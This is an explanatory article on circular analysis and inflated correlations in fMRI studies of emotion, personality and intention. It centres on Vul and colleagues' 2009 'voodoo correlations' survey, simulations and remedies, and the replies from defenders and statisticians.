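# Circular analysis and inflated effect sizes in brain decoding

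## How a brain scan becomes a claim about a mind

Circular analysis, also called double dipping or nonindependent analysis, means choosing part of a dataset because it shows an effect and then measuring the size of that effect on the same data. The choice favours measurements that noise happened to push in the right direction, so the measured effect is too large, and sometimes there is no real effect at all. Brain imaging is especially prone to this error because one scan yields tens or hundreds of thousands of measurements, and a published claim often rests on a handful of them. In studies of emotion, personality and intention, an inflated effect can seem to show that a scanner detects what a person feels or plans, though the error also occurs in research on other subjects. Small samples can inflate effects even without circular analysis, and both problems have since appeared in research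 that decodes internal states from language models.

### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which dates from the early 1990s, measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain work harder, they use more energy, and after a short delay nearby vessels widen and bring in fresh blood. This raises the local proportion of oxygen-rich haemoglobin, which increases the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal that the scanner detects. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) puts the signal's typical peak at five to six seconds after a stimulus, with a return to baseline at about twelve seconds and a small undershoot that takes until 25 or 30 seconds to settle. The signal from a half-second decision therefore lasts many times longer than the decision.

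The fMRI signal is also an indirect measure of neural activity. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes experiments that recorded electrical activity in the visual cortex of monkeys during scanning. The blood response followed a region's input and internal processing more closely than the neural firing that carries its output, and it stayed at full strength in cases where firing was absent. The signal may also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition. When a paper reports "activation", the scanner measured a change in blood oxygen, and any claim about neurons is an inference from that change.

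Researchers still dispute how safe that inference is. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), compared the BOLD signal with estimates of how much oxygen the tissue consumed. The Technical University of Munich, where the work took place, announced in *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator of the brain's energy* (2025) that a higher signal went with lower brain activity in around 40% of cases. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that at 77.2% of the locations the oxygen estimates were too noisy to tell a rise from a fall. Where the estimates were clear enough to tell, increases in the BOLD signal mostly matched increases in metabolism. One reviewer fairly objected that failing to detect a change doesn't mean that none happened.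 Even so, the 40% figure now looks much too high for increases in the signal, though decreases are still hard to interpret.

### From a scan to one number

A functional image is a grid of voxels, small boxes of tissue that each have one signal value at a given moment. An image typically contains 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, each covering 1 to 125 cubic millimetres, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*). Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us* estimates that a single voxel can represent about a million brain cells.

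Raw activity in a voxel is hard to interpret because almost any task engages most of the brain. People have to see the screen and press the button whatever the experiment is about. Researchers therefore work with a contrast, the difference in signal between two tasks. A volunteer might read words (task A) and look at patterns that contain no language (task B), in a mixed order such as A, B, B, A, A, B. Software usually averages each voxel with its neighbours to reduce noise, and in studies that compare people it also maps each brain onto a standard template, so that a given voxel is in roughly the same place in everyone. A regression then estimates how much the signal differed between A and B in each voxel separately, which produces a map with one contrast value per voxel.

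Some of those values will be large by luck. Researchers usually guard against this with a significance threshold. For each voxel, they compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero, and count the voxel as active only if p falls below a limit fixed in advance, commonly 0.05 or 0.001. This works well enough for a single test, but a typical scan involves about 130,000 tests. Even if no voxel had a true difference, a limit of 0.001 would let through 130 voxels on average (0.001 × 130,000). Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

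In the best-known demonstration, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They also asked it to determine what emotion each person must have been feeling, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009). At a significance threshold of 0.001 per voxel, 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched counted as active, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels counted as active, even at much looser thresholds.

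The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the limit by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 130,000 voxels gives each voxel a limit of about 0.0000004. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels resemble one another, so imaging software offers alternatives that account for the smoothness of the map. Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms among the voxels declared active. All of these corrections can miss real effects. Soares and colleagues warn that conservative ones do so especially in small samples, and that subtle cognitive and emotional processes may be affected more than obvious ones such as moving a hand.

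To compare a brain map with a questionnaire score, researchers need to reduce the map to a single number per person. They commonly do this by choosing a region of interest and averaging the contrast over its voxels. They can choose the region by anatomy, such as every voxel in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, or by function, such as every voxel that responded more to words than to patterns. Averaging reduces noise and replaces thousands of tests with one, but it also hides any response outside the region, so a widespread response can look local. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the voxels. If they chose them for showing a relation and then report that relation from the same data, the analysis is circular, an error also called double dipping.

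### Comparing people

With one brain measure per person, researchers can test whether people who differ in that measure also differ in temperament or behaviour. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives a large example, in which 4,423 people were scanned while doing a task that required them to respond to a "go" cue but hold back if a stop signal followed. Across the whole group, the researchers correlated each person's average difference in activation between successful stops and correct "go" responses with that person's average reaction time.

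The correlation r expresses how closely such points follow a straight line. If x is the brain measure, y the behaviour, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over all the people, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top of the fraction grows when people who are above average on one measure are also above average on the other. The bottom rescales the result to lie between −1 and +1, where 0 means no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An r of 0.8 is less than three times an r of 0.3, but it accounts for about seven times as much of the variation (64% versus 9%).

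A correlation is an effect size, which measures how strong a relation is. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no relation, and it depends on sample size as well as effect size. An r of 0.2 in a sample of 20 people gives a p of about 0.4, which is not statistically significant. In a sample of 2,000, the same r gives a p far below 0.001, although the relation is just as weak. Soares and colleagues complain that most neuroimaging reports give only the test statistic and leave out the magnitude of the effect.

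Before correlating a measure with anything, one needs to know its reliability, which is how consistent its results are when someone repeats it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual check is to give the same people the same anxiety questionnaire or the same scan twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If a person's score changes unpredictably between occasions, there is no stable value for another measure to correlate with, so low reliability limits how high an observed correlation can be expected to be.

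### Reading a state within one person

The other kind of claim concerns a single brain at different moments. A decoder is a statistical model that takes a pattern of activity across many voxels and predicts a stimulus, a state or a choice. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) used one to look for volunteers' intentions, which no one else could observe, in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*.

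Eight volunteers each completed eight runs of 32 trials in the scanner. On each trial, the word "select" appeared and the volunteer privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers that had yet to appear. The numbers came up after a delay of between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds. Two seconds later, the screen showed four possible answers, one correct for addition, one correct for subtraction and two wrong. The volunteer's button press revealed which task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay, which rules out movement preparation as an explanation for any signal found then.

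The researchers moved a small sphere, three voxels in radius, through the prefrontal cortex. At each position, they tested whether the pattern inside the sphere during the delay differed between the two intentions. For each run, they extracted one pattern for all the trials on which the person was about to add and another for all those on which the person was about to subtract, then trained a decoder to tell the two patterns apart.

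A decoder's score on its training data does not show how well it can classify new images. A sphere of that size holds about 120 voxels, and seven runs supply only fourteen patterns. With so many more voxels than patterns, a decoder can almost always find a weighting of the voxels that sorts all fourteen correctly, even if the patterns are pure noise. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) describes an even cruder way to get a perfect score, which is to store every image with its label and look the label up. Neither method would help with a new image. The only informative score comes from held-out data, which played no part in selecting voxels or fitting the model.

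Data are scarce, however, and setting a large part aside for good is expensive. Cross-validation lets every trial serve in both roles, though never at the same time. Suppose a volunteer completes 100 trials in five runs of 20, half of them "add" and half "subtract". In five-fold cross-validation:

1. Set run 1 aside, fit the decoder on the 80 trials of runs 2 to 5, and let it label the 20 trials of run 1. Say it gets 13 right.
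2. Discard that decoder. Set run 2 aside, fit a new one on runs 1, 3, 4 and 5, and test it on run 2. Say 11 right.
3. Do the same for runs 3, 4 and 5, with 15, 12 and 14 right.

That makes 65 correct labels out of 100, or 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder that labelled each trial was fitted without that trial. Guessing would get 65 or more right about twice in a thousand attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% margin of roughly nine percentage points either way if the 100 trials are independent. Varoquaux and colleagues found that error bars of around 10% are typical in real brain data. They recommend leaving out 10 to 20% of the data at a time, in whole blocks such as runs or sessions, because brain signals drift slowly and trials close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is thinking.

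Haynes and colleagues followed this scheme with eight folds, each time training on seven runs and testing on the remaining one. Decoding accuracy was highest at a position in the medial prefrontal cortex, where it reached 71% (p = 0.001). Overall activity there did not differ between adding and subtracting, so the information lay in the pattern across voxels. During the calculation itself, accuracy in the same region dropped to chance, while a region further back became informative.

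The experiment was careful, but the 71% needs qualification. It is the highest value on a map of many positions, and the highest of many noisy values tends to be an overestimate. Each test pattern also pooled all the trials of one kind in a run, around sixteen of them, so each volunteer contributed sixteen test patterns, and the decoder got about eleven right. This is different from reading a single decision as it happens. The Max Planck Society nonetheless announced the result, in *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007), as the decoding of secret intentions, and anticipated scanners that would detect a plan to reply to an email. Later work was more cautious. Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior can be decoded across the cortex when individual differences are considered*, built separate decoders of reaction time and confidence for each of 50 people and concluded that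 robust decoding takes several hundred trials per person. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* reports that a decoder trained on intentions in one context failed in another, but worked across different reasons for choosing the same action.

Evidence about differences between people does not transfer to claims about changes within one person, or the reverse. Across people, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up makes more. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Because of it, the stop-signal study with 4,423 people, which has the term in its title, also analysed the data trial by trial within each person. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* notes that depressed people as a group have blunted brain responses to reward, but little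 is known about what changes in one person's brain as depression develops or lifts. According to *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, decoders can recover a person's moment-to-moment ratings of feeling with large effect sizes, but associations between people are systematically much smaller.

Researchers make several choices before they can report a correlation of 0.8 between a brain region's signal and a temperament, or a decoder that identifies a hidden intention 70% of the time. They choose the contrast, the voxels and the threshold, and decide which data to hold out. These choices can make the signal seem more strongly related to what a person feels or intends than it is.

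## Before 2009: correlations higher than the measurements allow

In the early 2000s, several brain-imaging studies reported that activity in a small region correlated almost perfectly with people's feelings or temperament. In one of the best known, *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) asked whether being left out engages the same brain regions as physical pain. Thirteen college students played a computer ball-tossing game in a scanner. They believed the other two players were people, but a program controlled both. The students first watched the other two play, supposedly because of a technical fault, and then joined in. In the last scan they received seven throws, after which the other players ignored them for about 45 more. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about how distressed they had felt.

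The researchers subtracted activity during inclusion from activity during exclusion. The difference correlated with distress at r = .88 at one point in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and at r = .75 at a second point nearby. The anterior cingulate also responds to demands on attention, so its extra activity during exclusion might have had nothing to do with feeling hurt. The researchers gave two reasons for thinking this unlikely, the first of which was the strong correlation with distress. Scientific American reported that social rejection produces a brain response similar to that of physical pain.

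In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, published a year later, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2004) scanned volunteers while they received a painful stimulus and while they saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. The volunteers' scores on two empathy questionnaires had correlations of .52 to .72 with activity in the anterior cingulate and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples.

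*Emotion and attention interactions in social cognition* (Sander, Grandjean and colleagues, 2005) reported the highest correlation. Fifteen students heard two voices at once, one in each ear, speaking nonsense words, and judged whether the voice in one ear belonged to a man or a woman. On some trials one of the voices sounded angry. The researchers compared the brain's response to an angry voice in the attended ear with its response to one in the ignored ear, then searched the whole brain for places where this difference correlated with questionnaire scores. In the right cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain, it correlated at r = .96 with a scale that measures proneness to anxiety. Other peaks ranged from .83 to .94. The students had also filled in a second anxiety questionnaire, which correlated with the first at only .52. Taken at face value, the response to voices in a visual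 area predicted a student's anxiety score far better than another anxiety questionnaire did.

### How high a correlation should be

Vul and colleagues found such numbers puzzling because neither brain scans nor questionnaires give consistent enough results to produce them. Their argument uses a formula from classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with errors of measurement. Suppose that every observed score is a stable true value plus random noise. The reliability of the measure is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true values. Noise in a brain measure does not rise and fall with noise in a questionnaire, so on average it adds nothing to the top of the formula for r, which captures how the two measures vary together. It does add to the bottom, which contains the total variation of each measure. The observed correlation therefore shrinks:

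observed r = true r × √(reliability of the brain measure × reliability of the questionnaire)

With reliabilities of .7 for the scan and .8 for the questionnaire, a true correlation of .5 should show up as about .37. Even a perfect true correlation of 1 should show up as only √(.7 × .8) = .748, which the article gives as .74. A perfect correlation is implausible, since a single brain region would have to account for all the differences between people in a trait, and one contrast in blood oxygen would have to capture everything relevant that the region does. A correlation of .96 would be the expected result only if the true correlation were perfect and both measures had a reliability of about .96.

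The reliability figure of .8 came from research on personality tests. Viswesvaran and Ones had found reliabilities of .73 to .78 for scales of the "Big Five" personality traits, and Hobbs and Fowler an average of .84 for the subscales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. Vul and colleagues considered .7 to .8 somewhat optimistic for the shorter, often improvised scales in many imaging studies.

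There was less evidence on the reliability of fMRI measures, and the results varied widely. Kong and colleagues had people tap their fingers in six sessions and found correlations between sessions of 0 to .76, even though they looked only at areas that were active every time. Manoach and colleagues reported values from .23 to .93 for a memory task, with an average of .60. Johnstone and colleagues found values of .4 to .7 for the amygdala's response to fearful faces in sessions two weeks apart. The most favourable result came from Aron, Gluck and Poldrack, whose most common value for single voxels in a learning task was a little below .8. Vul and colleagues concluded that voxel measures would seldom have a reliability above about .7. None of these studies had tested the ball-tossing game or the angry voices, so the ceiling of .74 is a general estimate based on other tasks.

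The ceiling also applies to the average result, so a single small sample can exceed it by luck. An earlier version of the article by Vul and colleagues overstated the point in its abstract, which said that the reported correlations often exceeded what was "statistically possible". The published article says only that they were higher than one should expect. The same four researchers admitted in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) that the only absolute limit on a correlation in a sample is 1. One correlation of .88 among 13 people could be a fluke, but a literature full of such correlations needs another explanation.

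### What the survey found

To find out how common such correlations were, Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI articles using social terms such as jealousy, altruism and grief, and kept those that correlated a trait with brain activity across people. The resulting 55 articles contained 274 statistically significant correlations, many of them above .74. The method sections were too short to show how these numbers were calculated, so they emailed the articles' authors a few multiple-choice questions. They asked whether the reported correlation came from one voxel or an average of several, how the authors had chosen those voxels, and whether they had used the same data to choose the voxels and to calculate the final correlation.

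Replies came back for 53 articles. In 23 of these, the correlation came from a single "peak" voxel, the one with the strongest result, and in the other 30 it came from an average over several voxels. Seven studies defined their region by anatomy alone. Another 45 used brain activity to choose voxels, and all 45 used the same data for the choice and the correlation. Reusing the data does no harm if the choice is unrelated to the behavioural score. Ten of the 45 selected voxels that responded more to one task than to another within each person, and seven used some other method. The remaining 28, or 53% of the 53 articles, correlated every voxel with the behavioural score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels. (The categories add up to 52 rather than 53, and the article's appendix lists 29 nonindependent studies rather than 28. Neither discrepancy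 affects the argument.) The studies of rejection, empathy and angry voices are all on the nonindependent list.

In their reply, Vul and colleagues counted 78 correlations above the .74 ceiling, 66 of which came from nonindependent analyses. Correlations from independent analyses clustered around .6.

Vul and colleagues suspected that many of the true values behind the inflated correlations were far lower than .6. Journals mostly publish significant results, and the average study in the survey had 18 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation below about .47 is not significant at the usual level of 0.05, so weaker results would rarely have been published even when the analysis was sound. Much larger samples have since given smaller correlations. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of 884 people in which the highest correlation between personality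 and brain activity at rest was .27.

### A high correlation from random numbers

Selecting voxels in this way can produce a high correlation when no relation exists at all. Vul and colleagues showed this with a simulation that anyone with a statistics package can repeat:

1. Draw a random number for each of ten imaginary people, and call it their anxiety score.
2. Draw another random number for each of 10,000 voxels in each person, and call it brain activity.
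3. Correlate each voxel with the anxiety score across the ten people, which gives 10,000 values of r.
4. Keep the voxels with a positive correlation and a p-value below .01.
5. Average the kept voxels within each person, and correlate that average with the anxiety score.

The true correlation is zero for every voxel, but with only ten people, chance alone spreads the observed values across most of the range from −1 to +1. About 1% of the voxels, or 100 of the 10,000, pass a one-sided test at .01. Passing requires an r of about .72, and the voxels that pass have an average r of about .78, which is already above the ceiling.

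Averaging the voxels then pushes the figure higher still. Each selected voxel has a part that lines up with the anxiety scores, which is why it passed, and a part that is unrelated scatter. If activity and scores are both in standard units, then for each voxel

activity = r × score + √(1 − r²) × scatter

The part that matches the scores is the same in all the selected voxels, so it survives averaging. The scatter differs from voxel to voxel and largely cancels out. Averaging k voxels divides the variance of the scatter by k, from 1 − r² to (1 − r²)/k. The average therefore correlates with the anxiety scores at

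r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

If one voxel gives an r of .78, two give .87, five give .94, ten give .97 and all 100 give .997. Vul and colleagues ran 1,000 such experiments and consistently obtained very high correlations.

The formula assumes that the noise in one voxel is unrelated to the noise in the next, but in real scans neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because software has smoothed the image. Averaging therefore cancels less of the noise, and it would cancel none if the voxels were identical. Choosing the voxels inflates the correlation whether or not they share noise, even when a study reports only the peak voxel and does no averaging.

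The paper's second example used stock prices instead of brain data. Temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, appeared to predict daily changes in a set of stocks with a correlation of −.87. The procedure was to correlate the temperature readings with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days in late 2008, keep the instruments whose correlations passed a high threshold, and average those correlations. If the prices moved independently of one another, about 33 of the 3,315 would have reached −.72 or beyond by chance. There is no reason to expect the selected stocks to follow the weather in Alaska the next week, or the voxels in the simulation to predict anxiety in ten new people.

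Psychologists had come across this mistake long before brain scanners existed. Test designers often start with a large pool of questions and keep those that best predict some outcome, such as graduating from college. In 1950, Edward Cureton did this with random outcomes. When he checked the resulting test on the data he had used to choose the questions, it appeared to predict the outcomes well. He wrote that the only way to interpret such a figure was "Baloney!" Vul and colleagues thought that few good psychology journals would accept a questionnaire study that reported only its best items. They suggested that reviewers missed the same fault in imaging papers because the measures were unfamiliar and the analyses complicated.

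### Why the plots looked convincing

Many of these papers included a scatterplot of brain activity against behavioural score, with one point per person. Eisenberger and colleagues printed two. Such plots are normally a useful check, because one or two extreme people can produce a high correlation when everyone else shows no pattern. Readers can rule that out if they see that all the points lie close to a rising line.

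This check is not very informative after circular selection. A voxel reaches a very high correlation only if most participants' points fall near the line, so the search tends to pick voxels where noise happens to put the points near it. Averaging those voxels then brings the points even closer. The simulated data, which contained only noise, produced a tidy plot with no obvious outliers.

Vul and colleagues were at first surprised that some papers using this method also reported correlations near zero, because an analysis that inflated every correlation would have made those high too. They found an explanation in a study by Takahashi and colleagues (2006), who scanned men and women as they imagined a partner's infidelity. Activity in the insula correlated with self-rated jealousy about emotional infidelity at r = .88 among the men and −.03 among the women. In the posterior superior temporal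 sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, the correlation was .88 for women and −.07 for men. The paper reported the difference between the sexes as highly significant (p < .001).

The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it had the strongest correlation in its cluster with jealousy among the men, which inflated the men's correlation of .88. The women's scores were not used to choose that voxel, so their correlation of −.03 was a fair estimate. In the temporal region, the researchers had used the women's scores to make the selection, so the women's correlation was inflated and the men's was unbiased. Each comparison was therefore between an inflated correlation and an unbiased one, and the same selection procedure would have produced such a contrast even from random numbers. A real difference between the sexes might still exist, but finding it would require choosing a region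 without using either group's jealousy scores.

### What a correction for multiple tests leaves out

Most of the surveyed studies had applied some correction for the number of voxels tested. If done properly, a correction gives good grounds for believing that a correlation is not zero, but it does not make the reported size accurate. It can even make the inflation worse, because only voxels with higher correlations pass a stricter threshold. With 13 people, for example, a one-sided p-value of .005 requires an r of about .68, so no weaker correlation could have passed that threshold in the rejection study. Besides the .88 and .75, the study reported one other correlation between brain activity and distress, −.68 in the right ventral prefrontal cortex.

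Estimates of real effects are inflated in the same way. In another simulation, Vul and colleagues added a signal to a quarter of the voxels in an artificial brain slice and searched for clusters in which every voxel passed a threshold. Higher thresholds produced fewer false alarms but larger overestimates of the signal, because a voxel with a real signal was more likely to pass if noise had also raised its value.

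Some papers got the correction for multiple comparisons wrong. Eisenberger and colleagues required at least ten adjoining voxels to pass the .005 threshold, and stated that this kept the chance of a false positive below one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with the study's image size and smoothing, a cluster of that size appeared in nearly every run. Keeping the overall chance of a false positive below 5% would have required a minimum cluster of 41 voxels. Even if the brain filled only a tenth of the image, noise would have produced a qualifying cluster 60% of the time. Vul and colleagues traced the one-in-a-million figure to a misreading of a table in an older paper, which gave false-positive rates for a single two-dimensional slice with much less smoothing. A three-dimensional image offers many more chances for noise to form a cluster. The same misreading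 appears in a number of other articles, though not in most of this literature, as Vul and colleagues stressed in their reply. They thought that many of the reported relations were probably real but much weaker than published, and that a considerable number might not exist.

Whether the scan had revealed anything about anxiety itself depended heavily on the size of the correlation, which the analysis had distorted. A correlation of .96 between anxiety and activity in the cuneus would mean that this activity accounted for 92% of the variance in anxiety between people, which would be a major discovery with possible uses in diagnosis. A correlation of .1 would account for 1%, and many uninteresting things could explain it. For instance, anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which affect the BOLD signal.

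### Two ways to avoid the error

Vul and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is to choose the region without looking at the behavioural scores. In a study of rejection, the researchers would set the distress questionnaires aside while they analysed the scans. For each person, they could select the voxels within the anatomical boundaries of the anterior cingulate that were more active during exclusion than inclusion or, better still, use a different contrast or separate data to select them. They would average the activity in these voxels into one number per person, and only then compute a single correlation with the questionnaire scores. A few of the surveyed studies, including one by Kross and colleagues on sensitivity to rejection, had already worked this way. Another advantage is that the chosen voxels need not be in exactly the same place in every brain. However, the method can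 miss voxels whose activity varies with distress from person to person but does not increase on average.

The second remedy, split-half analysis, can find such voxels. Suppose each person completes four runs of exclusion and four neutral runs. The researchers use two of each to find the voxels that correlate best with distress, then measure the correlation in those voxels using only the other four runs. Noise that raised a voxel's correlation in the first half has no tendency to recur in the second. Halving the data makes each person's brain measure noisier by a factor of about √2, but every person still contributes to the final correlation, and the final step involves one test instead of thousands, so it needs no elaborate correction.

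Split-half analysis would have been hard to apply to the original rejection study because each person had only one exclusion scan, and a second surprise exclusion would have been less convincing. A more general limitation is that both halves of the data come from the same people. Suppose that, by chance, the more distressed members of a group of 13 also have a stronger response in some voxel, and that this response is a stable feature of their brains. The pattern will then appear in both halves, although it would vanish in a new group. Splitting the runs therefore removes the effect of chance noise in the scans but not of chance differences in who took part. Vul and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that their simulations had ignored these differences between samples, and that a sound estimate might require choosing the voxels in some people and testing them in others.

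Vul and colleagues urged laboratories that had published nonindependent analyses to reanalyse their data, which most would still have had on file. By the time of their reply, they knew of only one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, who had cross-validated across runs. The correlation fell from about .81 to about .56, so it accounted for 31% of the variation rather than 66%.

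## 2009: the replies to the "voodoo correlations" paper

Vul and colleagues first circulated their article online, under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". By early February 2009, Nature, New Scientist, Newsweek and Scientific American had all covered it, according to the blogger Neuroskeptic (2009) in *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI*. In January, Jabbi, Keysers, Singer (who had led the study of empathy for pain) and Stephan responded to criticism of their work with a rebuttal for the press. The blog The Neurocritic (2009) reprinted its eight objections in *Voodoo Counterpoint*. By the middle of the month, Vul and colleagues had posted a point-by-point answer, which the same blog excerpted in *Voodoo Counter-Counterpoint*.

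*Perspectives on Psychological Science* published the article in May, along with several commentaries and a reply. The journal's editors had asked for a more sober title, and the published one omitted the word "voodoo". Neuroskeptic, in *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, counted the change as a victory for the critics but thought the core argument had survived.

### Whether an effect exists and how large it is

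Lieberman, a co-author of the rejection study, wrote the longest defence with Berkman and Wager. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), they argued that the article had misdescribed how these studies reach their conclusions. In their account, a whole-brain regression is a single test. Researchers correlate every voxel with the behavioural score, apply a threshold that allows for the number of voxels, and conclude that a relation exists wherever a voxel passes. The correlation and scatterplot they print afterwards only describe the voxels that passed. For a given sample size, each value of r corresponds to exactly one p-value, so r adds nothing to the test. They include the plot to show that one or two unusual people did not produce the result.

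The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, agreed that it would be unsound to select voxels for their high correlations and then test those correlations for significance, but thought Lieberman and colleagues had made a good case that few of the surveyed studies did so. (Lindquist disclosed that he collaborated with Wager.) In their reply, Vul and colleagues said they objected to the size of the correlations, not to using a properly corrected whole-brain test to find correlations that differ from zero.

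Jabbi and colleagues thought that the correction solved this problem too. They wrote that correcting for multiple comparisons "eliminates the concern" about selected noise, and that the important question was often whether and where a correlation exists, rather than how strong it is. An example with invented numbers shows why a correction can help establish that a correlation exists but can't make the estimate of its strength accurate.

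Suppose researchers scan 18 people, the average number in the survey, and correlate each of 130,000 voxels with an anxiety score. A Bonferroni correction sets the limit at a p-value of about 0.0000004 per voxel. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about .90 to pass. Suppose also that the true correlation is .5 in a region of 5,000 voxels and zero everywhere else. Each voxel in that region has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of reaching .90, so on average about one of the 5,000 will pass. The other 125,000 voxels together will produce a false alarm in only about one study in 20.

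If a voxel passes, the researchers can be fairly confident that activity there is related to anxiety, and they will usually be right. But the correlation they report will be at least .90, which implies that the voxel accounts for at least 81% of the variation in anxiety, when the true figure is 25%. The correction has worked as intended, but the reported size is still badly wrong because no voxel with an accurate value could have passed. A more lenient correction would still impose a threshold, though a lower one.

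Statisticians call the first task detection, or inference, and the second estimation. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, used this distinction to defend the field. They pointed out that the random-number simulation and the stock-market example both assumed that every true correlation was zero. If a study controls the chance of any false positive at 5%, one can be 95% confident that every voxel that passes is real, so a simulation of pure noise has little bearing on its results. This criticism is fair, and Vul and colleagues admitted that their all-noise simulations might have misled some readers. But it does not solve the problem with estimation, because the voxel that passes in the example above usually has a real correlation and its value is still inflated.

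Nichols and Poline did not really dispute this. They described the published values as maxima from a search over 100,000 tests, which nobody should compare with an ordinary correlation between two questionnaires. They suggested that the criticised papers' only fault, if any, was not labelling the values clearly enough. In their view, readers also had a duty to understand the method, as geneticists do when they look at plots of hundreds of thousands of uncorrected p-values.

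### How the researchers had used the numbers

The defence so far depends on nobody having treated the correlations as measures of strength. Vul and colleagues checked the literature and found that Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute had made exactly the comparison that Nichols and Poline ruled out. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger's group compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation. They concluded that activity in the anterior cingulate accounted for nearly five times as much of the variation in how accurately people sense their own bodies as the questionnaire did (74% versus 16%). They also suggested that such methods might explain much more of human behaviour than self-report could. Canli and colleagues had stressed in 2001 how strong their correlations were by the standards of behavioural research, and Ochsner had called his group's correlations "insanely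 strong" in a Stanford press bulletin.

Lieberman and colleagues were right that the formal test did not depend on the size of r, but the reply's most damaging point is that some of the papers' conclusions did, including one of Lieberman's own.

Lindquist and Gelman added a reason to care about the size of a correlation even in papers that made no such comparison. So many things affect blood flow in the brain that a true correlation of exactly zero is implausible. With enough people, a study would find significant correlations over most of the brain, even after correction. Researchers would then learn very little from finding that a correlation differs from zero.

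The commentators proposed different remedies. Nichols and Poline suggested reporting a corrected p-value for detection and, separately, the change in behavioural score for each 1% change in the BOLD signal. This slope is easier to interpret than r, but it has the same bias if it is estimated from selected voxels. They acknowledged that it would still be post hoc.

Lindquist and Gelman preferred to estimate all the voxels together in a multilevel model. In their model, each measured correlation is the true one plus noise, and the true correlations come from a mixture of two groups, one bunched near zero and one more widely spread. The model pulls each measurement towards the overall average, and pulls noisy measurements furthest. In a simplified version with a single group, suppose that true correlations average .1 with a standard deviation of .2, and that one voxel has a measured correlation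 of .9 with a standard error of .25. The measurement gets a weight of .2² / (.2² + .25²), or about .39, and the average gets the remaining .61. The estimate is .39 × .9 + .61 × .1, or about .41. Lindquist and Gelman conceded that real voxels are harder to model, because neighbouring voxels have related noise and related true correlations.

### How much inflation

Lieberman and colleagues also argued that the inflation was small. They calculated that the circular correlations in the survey were on average only about .12 higher than the independent ones, and suggested that even this overstated the inflation. Researchers who choose voxels because they respond more to task A than to task B will tend to get voxels in which people differ little from one another, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation. Correcting for this raised the independent correlations by about .13, which would close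 the gap.

Vul and colleagues tested the second step with their own survey. A narrowed range should not affect regions chosen by anatomy alone, so correlations from those regions should be higher than correlations from regions chosen by task response. They found no such difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −.02 to .06, which excludes .13.

They also rejected the .12. The amount of inflation depends on the number of people, the threshold and the number of voxels, and also on the true effect and the noise, which nobody knows. It therefore varies from study to study, so no single constant can be subtracted to correct for it. An increase of .12 in r also adds more to the variation explained when r is already high. Going from .20 to .32 adds about 6 percentage points, while going from .84 to .96 adds about 22.

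The only direct measurement available, Poldrack and Mumford's drop from about .81 to about .56, is twice the figure that Lieberman and colleagues proposed. Vul and colleagues wrongly described it as an overestimate of r by at least a factor of two. In fact, r was about 1.4 times too high, while the share of variation accounted for was doubled. One dataset cannot establish the general size of the inflation, and testing on the same people probably left some of it in place. Still, .56 is a substantial correlation, so this result does not support the idea that circular analysis had created the relation from nothing.

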